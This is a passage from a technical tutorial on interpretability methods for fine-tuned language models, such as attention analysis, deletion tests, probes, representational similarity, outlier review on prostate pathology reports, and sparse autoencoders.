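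"Attention is not Explanation" next changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. In one negative review, most of the weight was on "waste", but a different set of weights concentrated on "was" gave effectively the same prediction. The paper argued that it is therefore misleading to say the model made its prediction because of "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. An exception was a model that predicted diabetes from discharge summaries, where a few telling words carried the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

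Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for every text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also thought that some of the tasks were poor tests, because models did almost as well without learned attention weights. When they forced the weights to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) for classifying news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute to performance on that task.

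They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights text by text, but on IMDb one such model had clearly different weights and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. To see whether the new weights were as informative, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network with no access to context. This network scored 0.905 on IMDb and 0.753 on diabetes with the original weights, but only 0.700 and 0.503 with the imitators' weights. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words were useful for the task, although a model could reach the same predictions without them.

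Both papers could be right because they tested different claims. Jain and Wallace wanted the one faithful explanation of a prediction, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter regarded attention as one of several possible explanations. Later work weakened the correlation test as evidence against attention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found that none of the methods agreed well with each other on a transformer, so poor agreement with gradients doesn't count against attention in particular. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a theoretical study, concluded that neither side had definitive support. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher argue that the formal case against attention contains errors. They report that attention weights filtered to keep only their effective part play a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

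None of this justifies reading a raw attention map as a list of important words. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that information also reaches the output by other routes. In a transformer, these include the feed-forward parts and the residual stream. A high attention weight is a reason to test whether a word matters, which is easy to do by deleting it.

### Testing the scores by deleting words

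DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for judging explanations, defined two widely used tests. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label and r the words that the explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the margin classifier gives a report a 0.95 probability of "negative", and a tool highlights *tumor* and *negative*. The probability is 0.60 without those two words and 0.90 with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results if deleting two random words barely changes the prediction.

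The invented classifier from the first section relied on the hospital's template, but the tool highlighted *tumor* and *margin*. Deleting those words might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, a comprehensiveness of 0.01. Such a low score would show that something was wrong, even though the urologist found the highlights convincing.

The results depend on how many words the explanation includes, so a common variation deletes words one by one, highest score first, and plots the predicted probability after each deletion. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly. Interpreto includes this test and its reverse, which adds words back to an empty text.

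The main objection to all these tests is that deletion produces unnatural text. It can leave a line such as "margin status for:", which no pathologist would write. A model may lose confidence because it was never trained on such lines, whether or not the missing words mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as one reason for judging methods by mathematical properties instead of experiments. The problem also affects occlusion, LIME and SHAP themselves, because they compute their scores from altered texts. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which someone builds a model that discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

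Results also depend on how words are deleted. A tool can cut a word out, replace it with a blank or substitute another word, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results are comparable only if every method is tested with the same kind of deletion. Some tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can do well on these tests simply because its scores leave more of the text in place, and proposes comparing methods when they retain the same amount of text.

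For margin status, the most convincing edit changes "negative" to "positive", because the result is still an ordinary report. Another language model could suggest natural replacements in less obvious cases, but then someone has to check that model too.

Retraining also addresses the problem of unnatural text. The tester removes the highest-scoring words from every training example, trains a new model on what is left, and compares it with a model trained after removing the same number of random words. Both models are therefore trained on text with missing words. If the first does much worse, the high-scoring words contained information that the rest of the text didn't. However, these are new models, and the original may have used the words differently.

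### Software engineering models trained on fragments

In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the input such models need. They trained two systems for each of three tasks: finding code that matches a description, summarising code, and spotting duplicate bug reports. They trained each system on the full data and again with 15%, 40% or 80% of the input masked.

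| System and task | Measure | Full data | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCS, code search | Right answer in the top five | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, code search (Python) | Search score | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Transformer, code summaries | BLEU (overlap with human summaries) | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| CODE-NN, code summaries | BLEU | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| HINDBR, duplicate bug reports | F1 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| DWEN, duplicate bug reports | F1 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

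Li and colleagues describe the losses as within 10%, but DeepCS fell by 13 percentage points and CODE-NN lost more than a quarter of its score. Most of these systems still did surprisingly well with a fifth of the input.

Li and colleagues also looked for "sufficient input subsets", the smallest parts of an input that keep the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. For the query "Read a text file line by line", the subset was "red" and "lin". Training on such subsets again gave results fairly close to those from the full data. They concluded that the models rely on statistical signals that mean nothing to people, and they call this reliance overinterpretation. None of the five experienced developers shown the masked query "L the ON" could find the matching code.

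The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The retrained systems show that the fragments contain enough information to learn from, but not that a system trained on full queries relies on fragments. The subsets are better evidence, because the search for them uses a model's confidence. Even so, a sufficient subset isn't necessarily what the model uses when it reads the full query. If either of two words is enough, each is a sufficient subset, and the model may respond to both. "Red" and "lin" are also what remains of *read* and *line*, the words that Li and colleagues consider most important in the query. They may look meaningless to a person but still be enough to pick out the right code from a limited collection.

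Li and colleagues extended the experiment to BERT, GPT and XLNet on general language tasks, again with small losses. These results are harder to interpret because masking is already part of how BERT learns, and the paper doesn't clearly separate masking during pre-training from masking the text the model classifies.

The practical lesson is to run the sufficiency test on a fine-tuned code model without retraining it. If the model confidently retrieves the same function for "red lin" as for the full query, the next step is to try queries that contain those letters but describe a different function. Wrong results for those queries would be direct evidence of a problem. Li and colleagues found that combining several models made the sufficient subsets larger, because different models tended to depend on different fragments.

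### Results on larger models

Much of the recent evidence comes from papers that propose a new method and compare it with older ones. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were recalling facts, answering questions about a passage and judging film reviews. The new method did best on all three, which is expected in the paper that introduces it. A more useful result is that every older method did much worse on the film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. The methods ranked in the same order on five other models, including versions of Qwen and Mistral.

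*DMDIntel* (2026) found a related weakness in integrated gradients on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful. Masking the top-scoring words reduced accuracy sharply, so the method had found words that mattered to the model. But it gave high scores mainly to a few openly toxic terms and missed much of the context that people had marked. It's unclear how much of this is the method's fault, because the model itself may have made little use of that context.

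*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* also found that methods differ in how much of the input they score highly. Some pick out a small set of words that is enough to produce the prediction, others cover more of the evidence, and some give high scores to nearly every word.

Margin status should be one of the easier cases, because a single line usually decides it. Judging how worrying a whole report is would be more like classifying the film reviews, and a list of the five highest-scoring words would probably leave out most of the evidence. Scoring sentences or sections might work better for that task. None of these three papers shows how well the methods work on specialist text, so a user still has to run deletion tests on their own reports.

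### When methods disagree

Scoring methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is unavoidable because methods can differ even when all of them are calculated correctly, as the two-word example shows.

Other differences come from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) trained classifiers on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, where no token has ordinary meaning. Plain gradients and integrated gradients still gave higher scores to different positions and different punctuation marks on the same task. A user can check for such biases by running a tool on a few hundred reports and counting how often the top score lands on punctuation or on the first few tokens. If it often does, deletion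 tests can show whether the model depends on those tokens.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a sequence of checks before anyone concludes that two methods disagree about a model:

1. Make sure that both explain the same output, such as the logit for "negative", and score the same units, whether tokens or words.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they treat missing words.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps. If LIME's top five words change from run to run, the problem is sampling error.
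4. Treat any remaining difference as a real disagreement.

Another test, meant to catch methods that depend too little on the model, is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and run the explanation again. If the highlights hardly change, they can't be explaining what the model learned. In published work on images, integrated gradients passed this test, while guided backpropagation, a variation on gradients, failed it. Passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A stricter test is to train a model with a known shortcut and see whether the method finds it.

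When scoring methods disagree, it is better to test the disagreement by editing the input. If occlusion gives the highest score to *negative* and integrated gradients give it to a numbered heading, the user can change each one separately, keep the rest of the report natural, and see which change moves the prediction. If neither does, the user can try changing both at once. Averaging the scores is a poor alternative because the methods measure different things, and the average doesn't measure any of them. Choosing the most sensible-looking explanation is worse because it rewards plausibility.

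## Comparing representations before and after fine-tuning

Attribution on a fine-tuned model alone can miss what the training changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which integrated gradients highlighted "headache" in a fine-tuned model's input, but the word whose score had risen most during fine-tuning was "mild". Finding changes like this requires running the same texts through the base model and the fine-tuned model, then comparing either word scores, as here, or activations, which researchers call the model's representation of a text.

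Hsu and colleagues' SUFO procedure combines four ways of studying representations: supervised probing, unsupervised similarity analysis, feature dynamics and outlier analysis. They applied it to five BERT-type models of the same size. BERT and Microsoft's TNLR are general models. BioBERT is BERT with further pre-training on PubMed abstracts, and Clinical BioBERT is BioBERT with further pre-training on hospital notes. PubMedBERT was pre-trained only on PubMed abstracts.

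Besides margin status, the models had to learn to identify seminal vesicle invasion and the primary and secondary Gleason grades from the 2,907 pathology reports. Gleason grades describe how aggressive the cancer looks under a microscope. Nearly all the reports had grades of 3, 4 or 5, and Hsu and colleagues left out the rest. Only 3% had a primary grade of 5.

### Probes

Probing a model takes four steps:

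1. Freeze the model's weights, run labelled reports through it and store a vector for each. SUFO uses the 768 numbers for the classification token after the last layer.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. For margin status, a linear classifier has 1,538 numbers to train.
3. Test it on reports that it wasn't trained on.
4. Do the same with a model whose weights are random, as a baseline.

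Hsu and colleagues probed the base models to see how well each suited the tasks, then fine-tuned them and tested them again. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Probe, average of four tasks | Fine-tuned, average of four tasks | Fine-tuned, primary grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.494 | 0.913 | 0.770 |
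| BERT | 0.493 | 0.924 | 0.858 |
| Clinical BioBERT | 0.487 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| BioBERT | 0.477 | 0.950 | 0.933 |
| BERT with random weights | 0.421 | – | – |
| TNLR | 0.378 | 0.913 | 0.763 |

The probe results are best read as a tie between PubMedBERT and BERT, although Hsu and colleagues conclude from them that PubMedBERT's activations contain the most useful information for these tasks. PubMedBERT leads by only 0.001. Each score is an average of three runs, and the standard deviations on single tasks ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 for these two models. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.012, twelve times the lead. BERT also did better on two of the four tasks.

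The comparison with random weights is more informative. PubMedBERT leads the random model by 0.073, nearly four standard errors, so its pre-training probably helped. More than half of that lead comes from margin status, where PubMedBERT scored 0.687 and the random model 0.529. On seminal vesicle invasion, the scores were 0.575 and 0.555, too close to tell apart.

TNLR did worse than the random model, which seems odd for a model trained on 160 gigabytes of text. A classifier that labelled every report "grade 3" would get a macro F1 of about 0.27 on primary grade, and TNLR's probe got 0.271. The probe may have failed to train properly, perhaps because the settings didn't suit TNLR's activations. After fine-tuning, TNLR had the highest score of the five models on secondary grade, 0.995.

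Fine-tuning changed the order completely. PubMedBERT fell from first to joint last, 0.046 behind Clinical BioBERT, and the whole gap comes from primary grade. On the other three tasks, PubMedBERT averaged 0.961 and Clinical BioBERT 0.959. The test set contained 11% of the reports, or about 315, so only nine or ten can have had a primary grade of 5. PubMedBERT classified 67% of these correctly and Clinical BioBERT 100%, a difference of about three reports per run. The nine or ten grade 5 reports account for a third of the macro F1 on this task.

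Hsu and colleagues blame overfitting to the rare grade, and suggest that mixed-domain models resist it better because they have also learned from general text. But the general models, BERT and TNLR, also got every grade-5 report right, so their low scores must have another cause, probably reports of other grades that they labelled 5. With so few true cases, a handful of such errors is enough to sharply lower the F1 for that grade.

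Hsu and colleagues also tried MedNLI, a public dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one clinical statement follows from another. When they gave it the same class proportions as primary grade, PubMedBERT's accuracy was 0.71 and Clinical BioBERT's was 0.76. With balanced classes, PubMedBERT was more accurate, at 0.83 to 0.73. This suggests that PubMedBERT handles imbalance less well. The models differed most on the middle class, with 30% of the examples, where PubMedBERT got 34% right and Clinical BioBERT 62%. The rarest class doesn't explain the gap, because both models got only 4% of it right.

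*MedProb* (2026), a newer comparison of models that take both images and text, also found no consistent advantage for medical models. On one set of medical questions, probes on the last ten layers of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 81.0%, against 77.1% for a medical model, MedVLThinker-7B. On pathology questions the medical model was slightly ahead, 82.8% to 82.1%. A team choosing between base models would do better to fine-tune two or three of them than to rely on small differences in probe scores.

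### Checking what a probe has learned

Probes on random weights do fairly well because a random network still gives different vectors to texts with different words, and a probe can learn from those differences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared sentiment probes on BERT with probes on randomly reinitialised copies. The probes on every layer of the pre-trained model easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. A reader who saw only the comparison with guessing would have credited the results to BERT's pre-training.

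A probe can also learn the task by itself, especially if it is large. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before BERT, and the task of tagging each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags in pre-training, so the probe has to memorise which word goes with which tag. They then defined

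selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The bigger probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't reliably help.

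Control tasks can also correct a misleading comparison with a random baseline. Probes had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6% of words tagged correctly) as on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors (96.3%), but their selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the probe on the trained layer had to use something closer to grammar.

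*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with this reasoning. Its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A model's vectors contain the identity of each word, so a high control score can come from the representation as well as from the probe's memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. It is probably safer to treat low selectivity as a reason to try a smaller probe.

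Control tasks don't transfer directly to whole reports. They rely on the same words appearing in the training and test data, but each report appears only once, so memorising random labels for the training reports doesn't help with the test reports. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used three other controls for whole texts. The first shuffled the training labels, and the second compressed the activations to 64 numbers by random projection. The third trained the same classifier on strings of three to five characters from the text instead of activations. This third control is especially useful for pathology. If character strings predict seminal vesicle invasion as well as PubMedBERT's activations do, the probe is not evidence that PubMedBERT has extracted anything beyond the wording.

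### Why information can be present but unused

Even with controls, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use, as noted in the first section. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For the simplest model, the probe was right 82.2% of the time when the model had trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.4% when it had trained on both tenses.

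Most of this information came from the models' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on ordinary data but started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In another test, on artificial strings, models retained whether a string contained the letter "c", even when the letter appeared at random and was irrelevant to the task. These were small, pre-transformer models, so the percentages may not apply to BERT. But BERT also starts fine-tuning with a lot of information from pre-training, and training on a task such as margin status does little to penalize keeping information the task doesn't need.

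Newer models provide more direct evidence. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) selected trials in which a model had given the wrong answer and trained a probe on its final layer. The probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. In *MedProb*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 62.4% of the pathology questions correctly when prompted, about 20 percentage points less than the probes on its last layers. Some of this gap may be because the probes were trained on labelled answers, which the prompted model didn't have.

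Suppose the hospital group from the first section trains a probe to predict which of its two sites a report came from, and the probe is right 98% of the time. That accuracy doesn't show whether the margin classifier uses the site information, which it may ignore. The layout swap described earlier is a better test, and the section on causal checks covers methods that change the activations directly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared reading information from activations with changing them. In Qwen3 14B, a linear method often recovered a word's category, but changing the activations along the same directions only weakly affected the model's predictions.

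Ravichander and colleagues argue that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a good probe can't predict the site from the activations used for classification, the classifier is less likely to depend on the site. However, a linear probe can miss information stored in a non-linear form. Probes also detect only properties that someone has labelled, whereas the sparse autoencoders in the next section need no labels.

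### Measuring how much a layer has changed

SUFO's next step needs no labels. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, checks whether texts that were close together in the base model are still close together after fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues took 1,000 random reports for each task and recorded the classification token's vector at each layer of both models. They calculated the distance between every pair of reports in the base model, which gives 499,500 distances per layer, and did the same in the fine-tuned model. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists:

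similarity = Σ (aᵢⱼ − ā)(bᵢⱼ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢⱼ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢⱼ − b̄)² ]

Here aᵢⱼ is the distance between reports i and j in the base model, bᵢⱼ is the distance between them in the fine-tuned model, ā and b̄ are the averages of these distances, and the sums cover each pair of reports once.

Three reports have only three distances between them. Suppose these are 1, 2 and 3 before fine-tuning and 2, 4 and 6 afterwards. The averages are 2 and 4, so the differences from the average are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2). The top of the formula is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the bottom is √(2 × 8) = 4, so the similarity is 1, the same as if nothing had changed, even though every distance has doubled.

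Now suppose that the two reports at distance 3 both have negative margins, and that fine-tuning moves them together and pushes the third, positive report away. The distances become 4, 4 and 1, and the similarity falls to −0.87. The score therefore changes when the reports regroup, but not when all the vectors are uniformly scaled, rotated or shifted together. This is often convenient, because a newly trained linear probe could undo those three changes. But if the final layer stayed the same, doubling every vector would double the differences between logits and make the classifier's predictions more confident without changing the score.

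In all five models, fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers and changed the middle layers somewhat, with the changes growing towards the output. Clinical BioBERT changed least on average and TNLR most. Hsu and colleagues take this to mean that Clinical BioBERT's pre-training text was closest to the pathology reports, but their own measurements don't support this very well. They measured closeness by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and PubMedBERT had the lowest (1.103, against 1.110 for Clinical BioBERT). BERT, which had no medical pre-training, was slightly closer to the reports by this measure than BioBERT (1.111 against 1.113). PubMedBERT also has a different vocabulary, so its perplexity isn't strictly comparable with the others.

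Many newer papers use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per text and each column's average subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same arrangement. Doubling every vector leaves CKA at 1 as well, so it makes sense to report a measure of size alongside it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a study much like SUFO. It compares Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, with four versions fine-tuned using LoRA, and measures CKA, a ratio based on vector length, and how well a probe at each layer identifies 16 types of cancer.

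Fine-tuning can change a model's representations significantly even when their overall similarity score is high. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning pointed in almost the same direction, but when a sparse autoencoder broke the same activations into separate features, the features differed significantly. The overall score may be high because a large component shared by all texts dominates it and hides smaller changes that matter for the task.

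### Which layers change, in BERT and in larger models

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, by Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), was the main study of this question before SUFO. They fine-tuned BERT for three tasks and compared its layers with the original's on individual words from Wikipedia sentences. The model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original at the second-to-last layer. The model fine-tuned to find answers in a passage stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. In the model fine-tuned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, the changes began at layer 4 or 5.

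To test whether the changes mattered, Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers and fine-tuned the rest. On the sentence-pair task, performance didn't drop much until they had frozen all but the last two layers or so. Question answering needed more than three trainable layers, and performance on the grammar task dropped with even fewer layers frozen. These results fit the similarity scores well, and are stronger evidence than the scores alone because they measure performance.

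Merchant and colleagues also used probes to check whether BERT had lost linguistic information. Across eight kinds of grammatical and semantic labels, no probe score fell by more than three points after fine-tuning. With random weights in place of BERT's, scores fell by 6 to 41 points. Earlier studies had shown that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts such as shared words between two sentences. They concluded that the linguistic information was still available but that the models perhaps did not always use it.

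Training new probes on the fine-tuned model can hide the fact that information has moved to a different direction, because the new probes can adapt to the move. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) therefore also applied the old probes, trained on the original BERT, to fine-tuned versions. In the top layers, performance dropped more with the old probes than with new ones. If an old probe fails and a new one works, the information has moved but is still there.

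Similarity also depends on the test texts. Merchant and colleagues found much larger changes on text like the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences. Anyone who checks a margin classifier with general text may therefore conclude that fine-tuning did little. It is best to run the comparison separately on pathology reports and on other medical text to see how far the changes extend.

Bigger models also show larger changes near the output. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end. CKA doesn't measure such shifts. The layer-by-layer profiles also seem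 repeatable. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* fine-tuned a model with three random seeds and found a correlation of 0.99 between the profiles.

There is less evidence that the layers that change most are also the most important to performance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, question answering and translation. The last tenth of the layers changed most. The researchers then estimated how much each internal connection contributed to performance, and checked the estimates by replacing the activations that passed through the top-ranked connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the ones that had changed most.

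Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result by training only some of the layers. On a test of school mathematics, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% when they confined a LoRA adapter to one block of middle layers and 28% when they spread it over all layers. Training only the top block worked badly, with the smallest OLMo2 model scoring 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. They also swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models, but the changes in their example were 0.003 or less, too small to tell us much.

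This seems to conflict with the freezing experiment on BERT, in which training the top few layers was enough for the sentence-pair task. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Choosing one of three labels for a pair of sentences probably requires less new processing than solving a mathematics problem, and grammar, the hardest of Merchant and colleagues' tasks by this measure, already needed deeper changes. A margin classifier may be more like the sentence-pair task, but a similarity plot alone is not enough to decide which layers to train, whereas freezing layers and measuring the F1 tests the choice directly.

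Some newer work measures changes at individual words. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights to detect dementia from speech transcripts. It trained one linear probe on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model. It then scored every token with both probes and coloured the differences, which shows which words and hesitations carry more of the dementia signal after fine-tuning.

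### Principal components over layers and checkpoints

A similarity score measures only how much the representations changed. To see how they changed, Hsu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the first two components turns each report's 768 numbers into a point that can be coloured by label.

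They made these plots for all 12 layers at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during fine-tuning). The labels were mixed together at first and separated into clusters as training continued, mostly in the layers where similarity to the base model dropped. For primary grade, the three models with medical pre-training began to separate the labels at around epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training reports), and BERT and TNLR at around epoch 9. The plots also support the claim that PubMedBERT overfitted, because its clusters were clean for the training reports but mixed for the test reports.

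Hsu and colleagues judged the separation by eye, so a gap of three epochs is a rough estimate. Someone repeating the analysis could train a small probe at each checkpoint and plot its scores, which would be easier to compare between models. Cluster plots need to use the same components for every checkpoint of a given layer. Otherwise the axes can flip or swap between plots, and the clusters will seem to move when they haven't.

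In the final layer of the fine-tuned models, the first two components accounted for about 95% of the variance on average. Hsu and colleagues checked whether these components also mattered for classification by rebuilding the vectors from the weakest component to the strongest. Performance jumped when they added the two strongest at the end.

This concentration is close to what one would expect of any well-trained classifier, though they present it as a finding about the fine-tuned models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes neural collapse, in which the final-layer vectors for each label bunch tightly around their average and the averages spread out as evenly as possible. Three averages lie in a plane and two lie on a line, so a classifier with three labels needs only two dimensions, and a margin classifier, which has two labels, needs one. The theory assumes that labels are equally common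 and that training continues after the model stops making errors, so it fits the pathology models only approximately.

The remaining 5% may still be worth examining. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object grouped under five labels. The classifier's vectors seemed to have collapsed into five clusters, but the small variation within them was enough to recover the original ten kinds. Similarly, two hospitals' templates could overlap completely on a plot of the first two components and still be easy to tell apart along other components.

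### Outliers reviewed by a urologist

The last step in SUFO looks for reports that don't fit any cluster. Because the two components can have very different scales, Hsu and colleagues divided each axis into intervals separately, which gave a grid of rectangles. Depending on the number of labels, they kept the two or three rectangles with the most reports and counted every report outside them as an outlier. A urologist then judged whether each outlier would be hard for a person to classify and, if so, why.

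The hard reports fell into five groups:

| Problem with the report | BERT | TNLR | BioBERT | Clinical BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label in the dataset is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two parts of the report disagree | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several findings have to be combined | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The finding is missing or the report is cut off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The answer needs interpretation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
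| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

One of the reports listed scores for five tumour nodules, which the pathologist had combined into a final score. Another gave only a total Gleason score of 7, so the reader had to work out from other details that it was 3 + 4 and not 4 + 3. A list like this is useful whatever it shows about the models, because someone can correct the wrong labels and a hospital can choose to send reports with missing findings to a person.

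Hsu and colleagues also conclude that Clinical BioBERT and PubMedBERT are better at detecting missing medical information. Their evidence is eight reports from those two models against two from the other three. But PubMedBERT had more hard outliers in general, and BioBERT had only one report of this kind despite its medical pre-training. There are so few cases that the difference could disappear if a handful of reports fell on the other side of a boundary.

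Hsu and colleagues also don't describe a similar review of reports from inside the clusters, so it's unclear whether outliers are harder than average. A better design would mix outliers with randomly chosen ordinary reports and not tell the urologist which were which. Having a second urologist review the same reports would show how much the judgements depend on the reviewer.

The biggest limitation is that the outliers came from the training data. Hsu and colleagues used it because the test set was too small to find the components reliably, and they acknowledge that this limits what the analysis can show about new reports. Using training data may also hide some of the faults the analysis is meant to find, because the model learns during fine-tuning to group each training report with others of the same label, even when the label is wrong. A mislabelled report that the model has memorised will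 sit in the middle of the wrong cluster and not appear as an outlier.

A hospital could get around this by saving the components and cluster boundaries from the training data and applying them to new reports. The training set would still provide enough data to find the components, but the model would not have seen the new reports' labels. After a few months, comparing error rates inside and outside the clusters would show whether the outliers are the reports that the classifier gets wrong.

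## Extracting concepts from a model's activations on domain text

The methods below find recurring patterns in a model's activations on a collection of texts, and a person then works out what the patterns are. Unlike probes, they don't need labels. This matters because nobody will label reports by template, for example, unless someone already suspects that the template matters. Recent research has mostly used sparse autoencoders, but older statistical methods need less compute.

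### How a sparse autoencoder works

The simplest approach would be to examine an activation's 768 numbers one by one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual objection, which is that a single neuron tends to respond to several concepts at once. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap. But any one piece of text involves only a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder therefore tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training one takes five steps:

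1. Run many texts through the model and record the activation x of every token at one layer.
2. Compute a raw score for every feature in the dictionary. The encoder does this by multiplying x by a matrix and adding a constant for each feature: u = W_enc x + b_enc.
3. Set most of the scores to zero. A top-k rule keeps the k largest. A threshold rule called JumpReLU keeps every score above a cut-off, which it learns separately for each feature. The scores after this step are f.
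4. Rebuild the activation. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its score and adds up the results: x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.
5. Adjust the encoder, the cut-offs and the directions to reduce a loss, and repeat.

For the threshold version, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with non-zero scores)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. A top-k autoencoder can drop the second term because k already limits how many features are used.

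Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, the raw scores are 3, 4 and 5. A cut-off of 4.5 leaves only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. With λ = 1, using this one feature gives a loss of 1. The first two directions could also rebuild the activation exactly, but using two features would give a loss of 2.

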